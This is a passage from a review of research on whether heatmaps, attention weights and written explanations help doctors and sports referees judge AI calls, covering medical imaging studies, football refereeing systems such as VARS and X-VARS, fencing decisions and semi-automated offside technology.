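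Heatmaps seem more helpful on a more ordinary mix of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that, on ImageNet's usual mix, people would be right 84.8% of the time with the label and confidence alone, and about 87% to 89% of the time with a heatmap as well. Easy images make up about three-quarters of that mix. When the AI labeled easy images correctly, people accepted 92% of the labels without a heatmap and 98% with Grad-CAM, which probably accounts for most of the gain. They also accepted 96% with the map unrelated to the AI, so much of the improvement may have come from drawing attention to the main object. Each of these figures is based on only about 100 answers.

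On the usual mix of dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than a simple rule that needed no human and accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50%. That rule would have been right 81% of the time. Most participants knew little about dog breeds and could not supply the knowledge the AI lacked. Referees know far more about kicks, but when the camera has missed the contact, they too may be unable to check the AI's call from the image.

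Nguyen and colleagues also compared each heatmap with a box that people had drawn around the object. The overlap between them barely predicted whether participants answered correctly. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and for dogs the correlation was close to zero. FST.ai's 83% overlap with referees' attention may be no better at predicting whether its heatmaps help referees make correct decisions.

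### Doctors grading eye disease

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The ophthalmologists worked unaided, with an AI's grades, or with its grades and a heatmap. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the heatmap's effect.

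| | Unaided | AI grades | AI grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse disease detected | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Milder or no disease correctly ruled out | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement in detection came from the AI's grades. Adding the heatmap raised detection by 1.2 percentage points and lowered correct rejection by 0.6 points. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. If the effects were real, the heatmap's value would depend on how common the disease was. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had moderate or worse disease, doctors with the heatmap would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms than doctors with the grades alone.

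Heatmaps improved doctors' accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced it for patients without the disease. Müller describes doctors in the study seeing problems in healthy eyes. A taekwondo jury may similarly see contact in a near miss, because they are looking for it and the heatmap highlights a place where it could have happened.

Heatmaps did help in some cases. For diseased eyes, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report that doctors' accuracy on a five-point scale was 47.5% unaided, 56.9% with the AI's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and the heatmap. Their abstract, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, is another account of the same experiment, with slightly different numbers of doctors and images. The heatmap was most useful when the image was poor, when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, or when doctors often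 missed a feature, such as scars from laser treatment. In each case, a doctor could look at the coloured area and see something there.

However, Sayres estimated that assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per image (conference report, Nale 2018). Grading sped up during the experiment, most of all with heatmaps, so practice would reduce the delay. But in the Fujairah trial the jurors had about four seconds for everything.

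### A heatmap that shows the fault

In a randomised study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a heatmap highlighting something irrelevant would alert clinicians to a faulty AI. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short case histories with chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing trouble. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with a normal model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

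As the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap coloured the bones, where low density is a sign of age, and left the lungs alone. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the AI changed their accuracy as follows:

| | AI call only | AI call and heatmap |
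|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the heatmap were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heatmap may therefore have had no effect, or may have prevented up to about two-thirds of the accuracy loss caused by the biased model, but clinicians clearly did not routinely recover most of their lost accuracy.

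This is strong evidence against relying on reviewers to notice a misplaced heatmap. The participants were professionals, the fault was visible, and many of them presumably knew that pneumonia affects the lungs. But they were diagnosing a patient, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. A jury under pressure to settle a score would be in much the same position.

### Why a sensible heatmap persuades people

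On most wrong calls, the heatmap would give reviewers less warning than one that coloured bones. In studies that Müller reviewed, people who saw a heatmap on an informative part of the image tended to infer that the AI was right. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, readable heatmaps could lead people to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct. This inference is partly reasonable, because an AI that ignored the foot and helmet could hardly judge a head kick well, but an AI can look in the right place and still make the wrong call.

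Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps contain a warning of errors that anyone could use, and found that the location of the colour reveals little. They ran two AI models on chest X-rays from the United States and Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per model. No doctors took part.

The researchers scored each heatmap by dividing the share of its colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 80% of the colour fell on a chest that filled half the image, the score would be 1.6. Evenly spread colour would score 1. For one of the models, typical Grad-CAM scores were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and mistaken findings of disease.

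Chapagai and colleagues then measured how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher score than a randomly chosen mistaken one. A useless score would give 50%. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the figures for the heatmap scores were 48% for one model and 52% for the other. Each model's own confidence did modestly but clearly better, at 65% and 66%. Adding the heatmap score to a confidence-based warning system never improved it by more than about one percentage point.

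The mathematics explains part of this. In one of the two models, the network averages its feature maps over the whole image and then adds them up with fixed weights to get a score for each disease. Grad-CAM uses the same maps and weights, so before it removes negative values, the heatmap obeys a simple rule:

Σ M = N × (z − b)

Here M is the value in each cell, N is the number of cells, z is the model's score for the disease, and b is a constant. With 100 cells and a score two points above the constant, the cells must add up to 200 wherever the colour lies. The heatmap divides the evidence that produced the score among the cells, so it isn't an independent check on that score. A confident mistake also needs strong evidence somewhere, and in these X-rays it was usually in the chest, as it was for correct findings.

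To check that the heatmaps depended on what the models had learned, Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final part of each trained model with random values and drew the maps again. The maps changed almost completely, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.13 to the originals, as they should if they depended on that learning. An overlay can therefore pass a test of faithfulness and still not help a reviewer identify which calls are wrong. The choice of method also matters. For one model, the scores from Grad-CAM and from LIME, a method that hides parts of the image to see what changes, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.45.

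A sports federation could run a similar test before involving any referees. Engineers would collect AI calls with known answers and check whether the heatmaps for right calls differ from those for wrong ones. If experts with unlimited time could not tell the two apart, a jury with a few seconds would be very unlikely to. Chapagai and colleagues tested only how concentrated the colour was, so a trained person might still find another difference.

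Heatmaps can also draw people's attention away from evidence elsewhere. According to work by Puri and colleagues (2019) that Müller reviewed, chess players could miss an important square when the heatmap failed to mark it. In a separate factory inspection experiment with simulated explanations, Müller and colleagues found that people were less accurate with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

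Eye-tracking would be a good way to observe this, but studies need to include wrong highlights. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) tested AI-drawn boxes on chest X-rays with three readers, and its main analysis covered only cases where the box marked a real abnormality.

### Finding systematic faults and training novices

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from experiments in which people look for a fault that an AI repeats, where Müller found the benefits most consistent. Participants who saw heatmaps were more likely to notice that a model relied on something it should have ignored. In two experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps made people less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a sound one. Professional developers said in interviews that heatmaps helped them find weaknesses and decide what to test next.

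Even with heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues' participants did not fully reject the biased models. Heatmaps helped with misleading associations, such as a background that usually appeared with one kind of object, but not with wrong labels in the training data or images unlike any the model had seen. Developers sometimes stopped searching after a few examples confirmed their first suspicion.

These results suggest giving heatmaps to engineers before a tournament. A juror sees the heatmap for only one kick and may dismiss a bright spot on an advertising board as an oddity. An engineer who saw the board highlighted in 60 of 500 calls would have identified a fault to fix.

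Training novices is the other promising use. In experiments by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart were more accurate in a later test. The heatmaps showed them where to find small differences they would not have noticed by themselves. Instructors could do the same with recorded kicks whose correct score they already knew, so trainees would have no wrong AI call to accept. Trainees would learn where to look but would still need other instruction on how a scoring impact differs from a light touch.

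Example images can supply some of the information a heatmap leaves out. Heatmaps combined with information about what the AI had recognised, such as similar images, worked better than ordinary heatmaps in every relevant study Müller found. Researchers often designed these studies to demonstrate a new method, so the results may overstate the benefit. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, examples by themselves helped with everyday objects but increased acceptance of wrong dog labels almost as much as the worst heatmap did. Similarly, showing a jury three earlier kicks that scored might persuade it to accept an AI's wrong call that the current kick scored when it just missed.

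The best form of heatmap can also depend on the user's experience. In a study of bone fractures by Famiglini and colleagues (2024), more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with red and blue used to show whether there was a fracture. If this applies to referees, trainees and Olympic jurors may need different displays.

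### Newer studies with clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed AI explanations of medical images. Most used heatmaps or similar methods. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured them.

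The second result is weaker than it looks, because some of these studies compared explained AI with no AI at all. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, so the AI's answer could account for the whole improvement. In the only trial during live care, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

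Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong AI advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both studies that found protection used designs meant to make clinicians reconsider, such as presenting arguments for opposing answers. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong.

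*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explained AI, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Its result therefore provides little evidence about over-reliance, and the paper recommends testing wrong advice next.

Clinicians can also reject heatmaps outright. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of AI for a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained that the highlights were too broad or in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Experts who distrust a system may reject its correct calls as well as its wrong ones.

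People may not notice how an explanation affects them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists saw either the features behind a particular AI answer or a more general comparison with typical cases. Those who saw the specific features were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, mostly without realizing that the explanation had influenced them. Interviewing referees would therefore be a poor way to find out whether an overlay had swayed them.

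Experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI calls. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment measured the effect of the suggestion alone, so it cannot show whether a heatmap would weaken or strengthen that effect. But since even the experts made many more mistakes, there is little reason to assume that senior referees would be immune.

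### From still images to a live review

None of the participants in these experiments were watching a kick. A replay gives a juror evidence that a photograph lacks, such as a head snapping back after contact, which might make a wrong AI call easier to reject. The overlay can also distract more in a replay, because its colour can move from frame to frame while the juror is trying to follow the foot.

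Participants also had more time than jurors in fast sport would. Nguyen and colleagues told them to expect about 50 minutes for the whole session, including instructions, five practice images and 40 questions, which allows roughly a minute per image. Jurors with a few seconds would have less chance to compare the heatmap with the rest of the picture, and might rely more on the AI call. They might also ignore the heatmap altogether, as some participants in the image experiments did when they relied on the label.

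How people capture the image affects the AI as well as the reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, reports a test in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve their decisions about whether to take a tissue sample. Camera positions could cause similar variation in sport. Chapagai and colleagues found that, for one of their models, heatmaps with more colour on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the American training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A referee who learned at one venue which heatmaps look suspicious might therefore misjudge them at another.

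Even in medicine, the answers that researchers test people against can be wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance among 51 people working with AI on medical images. The rate appeared to be 15.6% by the original labels, but it was 7.8% when the researchers used independent radiologists' answers and kept only the 27 unambiguous images out of 50. Under the original labels, some correct decisions had been counted as mistakes and some mistakes as correct. A study that treated a taekwondo jury's verdict as the truth could misjudge an overlay in the same way.

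## Football fouls: giving referees an AI recommendation

In most of the medical experiments, researchers could find out whether the AI was right. This is harder with football fouls because experienced referees often disagree about them. An article on video refereeing in Fortune (2026) separates measurement problems, such as whether a player was offside, from judgement problems, such as whether contact was enough for a penalty. A graphic showing exactly where a player stood may settle an offside decision, but a referee who sees a tackle clearly can still be unsure whether it was reckless.

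Professional leagues employ a video assistant referee (VAR), an official who checks replays and advises the referee on the pitch. Few other leagues can afford one. *Towards an AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football*, by Held, Cioppa and colleagues, describes software that could do a similar job without extra officials. VARS analyzes an incident from one or more cameras and recommends a decision, which the referee can reject.

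### From camera views to a sanction

VARS normally receives the live broadcast view of an incident and at least one replay. Each clip lasts one second and has 16 frames, usually eight from before the foul and eight from after it. The software shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. If the broadcast picture was 1,920 pixels wide, an eight-pixel gap between a boot and a shin would become about one pixel.

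A neural network converts each clip into a list of numbers that summarizes its content. VARS merges the lists from all the views and passes the result to two classifiers. One classifies the incident as one of eight types, including a tackle, a hold, an elbow and a dive. The other predicts the sanction: no offence, a foul without a card, a yellow card or a red card.

The merging step uses attention, which here means a weight for each camera view. VARS compares every view with the others and with itself:

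S = (fW)(fW)ᵀ

Here f holds the lists of numbers, one row per view, W is a set of weights learned in training, and each entry in S measures how well two views match. The software replaces negative entries with zero, adds up each row and divides by the total for the whole table. An invented example with three views gives these weights:

| | Live view | Replay 1 | Replay 2 | Row total | Attention |
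|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live view | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Replay 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 37% |
| Replay 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 37% |

A view gets more weight if it resembles the others. Held and colleagues reason that such a view shares content with several cameras, so it is likely to matter. In the two incidents they show, the replays got more weight than the distant live view, as a referee would probably want.

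In a disputed tackle, though, the most useful camera view may be the one that differs from the rest. Two replays from the side might both seem to show a boot hitting a shin, while a camera behind the goal shows a gap between them. If that camera's view replaced the live view in the example, it would get only 26%. Training can reduce the problem by adjusting W, and a view with strong features can gain weight from its match with itself. Even so, a view with a low percentage can still be useful to the referee.

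Held and colleagues suggest using these percentages to help a VAR choose among up to 30 cameras. This would be a simple overlay, showing which view counted most but not what in that view mattered. It might save time in the same way as automatic cueing in taekwondo. They did not test this use with referees.

VARS identified the type of foul correctly in 50% of test clips and the sanction in 46%. The best results without attention were 45% and 43%. The sanction figure is weaker than it looks, because a program that always answered "foul without a card" would be right about half the time. In *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (Jacobus, Sait and colleagues, 2026), 355 of 693 clips taken from the same collection have that grade, the lowest for severity.

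Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates for the four sanctions, so always giving the same answer scores 25%. VARS scored 34%. Only 27 of its 2,916 training incidents were red cards. Other teams have since worked on the same task, and *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (Giancola, Cioppa and colleagues, 2025) ranks 24 methods for it.

### How much referees disagree

Held and colleagues also showed 77 of the test incidents to 15 certified referees and 15 amateur or club players. Everyone saw three camera views at once and could replay them, slow them down or step through them frame by frame, with no time limit.

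| | Type of foul correct | Sanction correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 75% | 58% | 41.5 seconds |
| Referees | 70% | 60% | 38.0 seconds |
| VARS | 60% | 51% | 0.12 seconds |

The players and referees did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the referees were more confident about the sanctions. Both groups did better than VARS, but they also had more information, since they saw five seconds of video at 25 frames per second. The statistical test treats VARS's score of 39 correct sanctions out of 77 as exact, although VARS might have got several more or fewer right on another set of clips.

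The correct answers were a professional referee's labels, so a referee's score of 60% means 60% agreement with those labels. The referees agreed little with one another. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.213, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two referees would get about that score if they agreed on 45% of incidents and chance alone would produce 30% agreement, since (0.45 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.21.

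Seven of the referees worked in their country's top league. All seven chose the same sanction in 16% of the incidents, and they split three ways in 28%. The eight less experienced referees were unanimous in 2% and split three ways in 38%.

Held and colleagues describe an incident in which some referees gave no foul because the defender had played the ball, while others gave a yellow card because he had disregarded the danger to his opponent. These referees could agree on every detail of the contact and still reach different decisions, so a clearer picture of it would not have helped them.

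This makes over-reliance difficult to measure. If a referee switches from "no card" to "yellow card" after seeing the AI call, and the reference label is "no card", the referee may have accepted a mistake or adopted a view that half of their colleagues share. Researchers could test only incidents on which a large panel agrees, or give partial credit based on how many panel members chose each sanction. Testing only agreed incidents would make the answers more reliable but leave out the incidents where referees most want help.

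### Four ways of offering a recommendation

Held, Cioppa and Giancola (2025), in *Enhancing Football Refereeing with AI*, then tested what happens when referees receive the VARS recommendation. They compared four conditions, with 20 referees in each:

| Condition | When the referee saw the AI call |
|---|---|
| No assistance | Never |
| Constant assistance | For every incident |
| Confident only | When the model was confident |
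| On request | When the referee asked for it |

Each referee watched 25 incidents from three camera angles and decided whether there was a foul and how severe it was. Referees with VARS were significantly more accurate, quicker and more confident than those without it, and they agreed with one another more.

This study is the most direct evidence so far that an AI call can help sports officials. Unlike the Fujairah taekwondo trial, it had a comparison group doing the same task. But no group saw the same recommendations with a heatmap, a skeleton or the camera percentages added, so the result cannot show whether an overlay helps.

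*Enhancing Football Refereeing with AI* is an unpublished conference abstract, and no fuller paper appears to be public. It reports no effect sizes, no comparison among the three kinds of assistance, and no results for incidents where VARS was wrong. The last omission matters most, because overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, as in the earlier example of a hundred calls.

Suppose a referee working alone is right with probability r, and the AI is right with probability p, independently of the referee. The referee switches to the AI's answer in a share a of the cases where only the AI is right, and in a share b of the cases where only the referee is right. Following the AI then improves accuracy if:

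a × p × (1 − r) > b × (1 − p) × r

With the earlier figures for sanctions, r is 0.60 and p is 0.51. To become more accurate, the referee would have to be more than 1.44 times as willing to switch to a right AI call as to a wrong one, which takes some skill. If p were 0.80, a referee could be up to 2.7 times as willing to follow wrong advice as right advice and still become more accurate. How to interpret the improvement therefore depends on how often VARS was right on those 25 incidents. The referee's and the AI's mistakes are probably not fully independent, because a hidden contact is hard for both to judge, but the same reasoning applies.

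Better agreement among the referees is ambiguous, as it was among the taekwondo jurors, because it can come from copying the AI. If two referees agreed with each other 45% of the time, the AI also agreed with each of them 45% of the time, and each referee adopted its answer in a random 30% of incidents, their agreement would rise to about 50%. The increase would come from incidents where both copied the same answer, right or wrong. A league might still value the added consistency, since clubs complain when similar fouls get different sanctions.

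The researchers may already have the data to settle this. If VARS was wrong on about half of the sanctions, the 20 referees with constant assistance each judged about 12 incidents with wrong advice, making around 240 decisions in total. The unassisted referees judged incidents under the same conditions. Comparing how often each group gave the AI's wrong answer on the same incidents would show how much the recommendation misled referees. With the modest correlation assumed for taekwondo, those 240 decisions would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones, enough to detect a large effect.

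The other two kinds of assistance need separate results. When VARS shows only its confident calls, a referee who sees no call can infer that the incident may be difficult, and the benefit depends on whether VARS is more confident when it is correct. Referees who ask for help are probably already unsure, so they may accept the answer more readily than in other incidents. Researchers in other fields have also varied when people see AI advice.

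### A second AI teammate

Low, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Time added on*, asked people to decide whether excerpts from English Premier League matches showed a foul, working with either one AI teammate or two. People took longer to decide with two teammates, but their accuracy and confidence did not change.

The published abstract doesn't give a sample size, so the study may have missed a small benefit. The comparison also used one AI teammate as its baseline, so it can't show whether that first teammate helped.

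The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time when choosing between foul and no foul. If their errors are independent, they will be right about 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, perhaps because they were trained on the same clips, they will be right only 80% of the time when they agree. A referee who sees two matching answers can't easily tell which case applies. Low and colleagues' result shows that extra advice can slow a decision without improving it, and adding an overlay to a recommendation could do the same.

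### Explaining a foul in words

Referees normally justify a decision in words, by describing the contact and how dangerous it was. In *X-VARS*, Held, Itani and colleagues (2024) built a version of the system that explains its decisions this way. They collected more than 22,000 answers, averaging almost 25 words each, from over 70 referees to questions such as "What card would you give? Why?"

X-VARS first uses a network trained on fouls to predict the type of foul and the sanction from a single camera view. It then passes those two labels to a language model as text, along with a numerical description of the video. The language model writes an answer in the style of the referees' explanations, for example that a player deserves no card because he held his opponent's shirt without being unsportsmanlike.

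During training, the developers gave the language model the reference labels instead of the first network's predictions, which were often wrong. This could have taught it to justify any label it received, but in testing its sanction matched the predicted label only 76% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. Its sanction matched the reference in 62% of test clips, but its balanced accuracy was only 35%, almost the same as VARS's.

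A fluent explanation may be wrong even when the decision it supports is right. In one clip, the human referee wrote that the defender had briefly held the attacker's arm. X-VARS correctly recommended no card but described a hold on the jersey. A version without the predicted labels also recommended no card but described the defender pushing the attacker in the back.

Held and colleagues asked 20 referees, who did not know whether a referee or X-VARS had written the explanations, to rate explanations for 20 clips each. The referees considered whether each explanation fitted the video and the Laws of the Game.

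| Rating out of 5 | Written by referees | Written by X-VARS |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 or 5 | 79% | 76% |
| 1 or 2 | 13% | 20% |

X-VARS came close to the human standard, and the raters found its explanation more convincing than the referee's in 46% of the clips. It did worst on fouls that were rare in its training data, such as pushes and elbows to the face.

These ratings are higher than the system's accuracy would suggest. If the 76% and the 62% applied to the same clips, at least 14% of the explanations would have been rated good despite supporting a sanction that differed from the reference label. Some of those sanctions were probably reasonable, given how much referees disagree. In other cases, a well-written explanation may have persuaded a rater who would otherwise have objected. Held and colleagues do not report any decisions the raters made before reading the explanations,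 so we cannot tell these cases apart.

### From fencing movements to a rule

In foil fencing, lights show when a fencer has scored a hit, but if both fencers hit, the referee must decide who had right of way. *FERA* (Chen and Wang, 2025) divides this decision into steps that a person can inspect. Its software tracks both fencers' joints from one camera and describes each frame with 101 numbers, such as joint positions, angles and speeds. A network uses these numbers to label 12 kinds of movement, including lunges and parries, and five blade positions. A language model then receives a timed list of each fencer's movements, along with the relevant rules, and returns "left", "right" or "none" with a short reason.

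In Chen and Wang's one complete example, the left fencer steps forward, beats the opponent's blade, and lunges from frame 134. The right fencer retreats and begins a counterattack at frame 138. The software awards the touch to the left fencer because that fencer started the attack and nothing interrupted it. The referee made the same decision.

The list of movements makes this explanation easier to check than a general statement about "low intensity". A referee can go to frame 134 and see whether the lunge had begun. At 25 frames per second, the two actions started only 0.16 seconds apart, so an error of a few frames could matter.

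The weakest part is recognizing the movements. The network's macro-F1 score was 0.549, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many of the network's labels are correct with how many of the real movements it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over all categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Parries make up only 3% of the labelled movements, and the pose software does not detect the blade. If the network missed a parry that interrupted the attack, the language model could apply the rule correctly to the remaining movements and still award the touch to the wrong fencer.

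Chen and Wang suggest that the language model can often recover the right decision when the network misses a minor action. This would improve the score but could make the explanation misleading, because the reason would be based on an incomplete account of what happened. They also trained the language model to reproduce the official decisions, so it may have learned to produce a reason for the likely result. A simple test of faithfulness would be to change one movement in the list and check whether the decision and the reason also change.

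Chen and Wang acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of the explanations because television footage does not include the referee's reasoning. They call for a study that measures both the accuracy of the decisions and the usefulness of the reasons.

### Can a good explanation expose a bad call?

None of these studies tested whether reasons in words help a referee reject a wrong AI call, and other research gives some cause for doubt. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), a paper on baseball umpiring, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

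Unlike a heatmap, an explanation in words can make a claim that the video contradicts. If the explanation is "the defender never touched the ball" and the replay shows a touch, the referee has a definite reason to reject it. A coloured patch over the ball would be consistent with either a touch or no touch. But this works only if the explanation includes the doubtful fact and the referee has time to check it. An explanation such as "careless but not reckless" gives the referee much less to look for.

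Quoting the rulebook makes an AI's explanation sound more authoritative, but it doesn't improve the video evidence. In *SoccerRef-Agents*, Meng, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one AI model describes the video in words, others use the description to find relevant rules and past cases, and a final one decides. Three certified referees rated its explanations of video clips at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 2.73 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that sometimes invented plausible rules. Yet the system chose the right sanction from four options in only 40.2% of 600 clips. Without the part that consults the rules, its accuracy was 42.5%.

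That difference could be chance, but it fits the way the system works. The system answered 79.6% of written referee exam questions correctly, so its main problem was probably understanding the video. If the first model describes a contact that never happened, the rest of the system may find the correct rule for that description. A referee would then see an accurate quotation from the Laws of the Game and might trust the whole explanation.

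To test this, researchers could compare recommendations with and without reasons. Some wrong calls should come with a false statement that the video disproves, and others should describe the contact accurately but apply the wrong standard, because referees may be good at catching one of these errors and poor at catching the other.

Jacobus and colleagues propose showing referees similar past fouls and the decisions made on them, then letting the referee decide. They warn that systems that give explanations can be overconfident or describe things that did not happen. Finding useful past cases is still difficult. Their best search method returned at least one confirmed match in its first ten results for only 4.6% of incidents, versus 1.4% for random selection. The true rate may be higher, because reviewers had checked only about five of the 2,916 possible matches for each incident.

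An AI's mistake can also affect which past cases are retrieved. In one example, VARS classified an elbow as an ordinary challenge, and the search then excluded every earlier elbowing foul. A referee would have seen challenges that seemed to confirm the classification and none of the elbowing fouls that might have cast doubt on it.

### Seeing fouls in clean play

Most of these football tests used incidents that someone had already picked out as possible fouls. A system in regular use would also have to process a lot of legal contact. *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general video models on 925 clips from 11 sports, with 6,475 questions written by certified referees. The best models answered about 60% correctly. They were better at detecting an incident and identifying the players than at explaining the decision or finding the exact moment.

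Xu and colleagues then collected 20 clips of normal play from each sport and gave two of the models the same kinds of questions, always with an option such as "no foul". The table shows how often the models found an offence that wasn't there:

| Question about a clean clip | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a foul? | 37.7% | 12.7% |
| Which foul is it? | 63.6% | 41.6% |
| Which foul is it? (suggestive wording) | 76.8% | 60.4% |
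| Which penalty applies? | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Which penalty applies? (suggestive wording) | 76.8% | 74.9% |

Asking which foul occurred made both models much more likely to find one. This problem could also affect systems like X-VARS, which answers the question "What card would you give?" Held and colleagues observed that X-VARS mostly kept its decision when a user suggested a red card, but they did not measure this on clips without a foul.

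Gemini detected a foul in 74.2% of the clips that contained one, and Qwen in 50.8%. But Gemini also called fouls more often on clean clips. Its rate was 36.5 percentage points higher on clips with fouls than on clean clips, and Qwen's was 38.1 points higher. Gemini's higher detection rate may therefore reflect a greater tendency to call fouls more than a better ability to recognize them.

False alarms matter more when fouls are rare. If 10 of 100 challenges were fouls and Gemini performed at the same rates, it would flag about 41 challenges, and only 7 of them would be fouls. A referee who checked each flagged challenge carefully would reject most of the AI's calls, while one who trusted the system would often stop play for legal contact. Gemini also sometimes gave false evidence. For one normal body check, it described a penalty signal that the referee had not given.

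These results are for models released in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The most useful comparison would include clips with and without fouls and carefully examine the effect of the soundtrack. Adding sound raised Gemini's overall score from 60.6% to 76.5%, but Xu and colleagues found their clips by searching the commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so the soundtrack may often have contained the answer. In a real review, a system that used audio of the whistle and commentary could repeat the original decision to the referee, who might mistake it for an independent second opinion.

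## Football offside: guiding lines and digital players

An overlay that shows players' positions ought to be especially useful for offside, because whether an attacker is in an offside position is a matter of fact. Tackles leave more room for disagreement, since referees can agree on every detail of a tackle and still disagree about the card. Under Law 11, what counts is where the attacker is when a team-mate plays the ball. The attacker is in an offside position if some part of the body, leaving aside the hands and arms, is past the halfway line and nearer the goal under attack than the ball and all but one of the defending team, counting the goalkeeper. Officials may still have to judge whether the attacker interfered with play.

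### The moment and the place

An offside call requires measuring when the ball was passed and where each player's body was at that moment. With ordinary video, an operator picks the frame in which the foot meets the ball, then places one line on the attacker and another on the defender. The software uses the pitch markings to work out how a line parallel to the goal line should slant in the picture. Shoulders and knees are above the ground, so the operator also has to drop a vertical line from them to the grass.

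Semi-automated systems take both measurements with cameras and a sensor. FIFA's *Semi-automated offside technology* describes the version used at the 2022 World Cup. Twelve cameras under the stadium roof tracked the ball and up to 29 points on each player, 50 times a second. One camera can give only the direction of a knee, so the system located the knee where the lines of sight from several cameras crossed. A motion sensor inside the ball sent data 500 times a second, which let the software time the kick far more precisely than the cameras could. The software alerted the video officials if the attacker who received the ball had been offside at that moment.

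The cameras record the players every 20 milliseconds and the sensor records the ball every 2 milliseconds, so most kicks fall between two camera frames and the software has to estimate where the players were. This is easy for a torso moving at a steady speed and harder for a swinging leg. If a foot speeds up by 5 metres per second between two frames, a straight-line estimate could misplace it by about 1.25 centimetres.

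### Who checks the measurement, and when

In FIFA's 2022 procedure, video officials had to manually check the kick point the software had selected and the offside line it had drawn before telling the referee. At the Club World Cup earlier that year, FIFA gave this job to an assistant VAR who dealt only with offside. Referees usually accept a positional offside without going to the pitch-side monitor, so the video officials' check may be the only human check on the measurement.

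Spectators saw the 3D animation only after the referee had confirmed the decision. The system generated it from the same positional data used for the call, which makes it a faithful overlay in the sense used earlier. But if the software had put a defender's knee five centimetres too far from the goal line, the animation would have put it there too, and nobody watching could have seen the mistake.

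The order may have changed since. 何 (2026), in *VAR应在出现“清晰且明显的失误”时才介入复核*, quotes Li Haipeng, a director at China's national sports research institute, on the system at the 2026 World Cup. Li says a clear offside produces an alert and an animation together, and the animation goes to the VAR's room, the stadium screens and broadcasters. A VAR who receives a finished animation while still checking the call has more reason to think the matter is settled.

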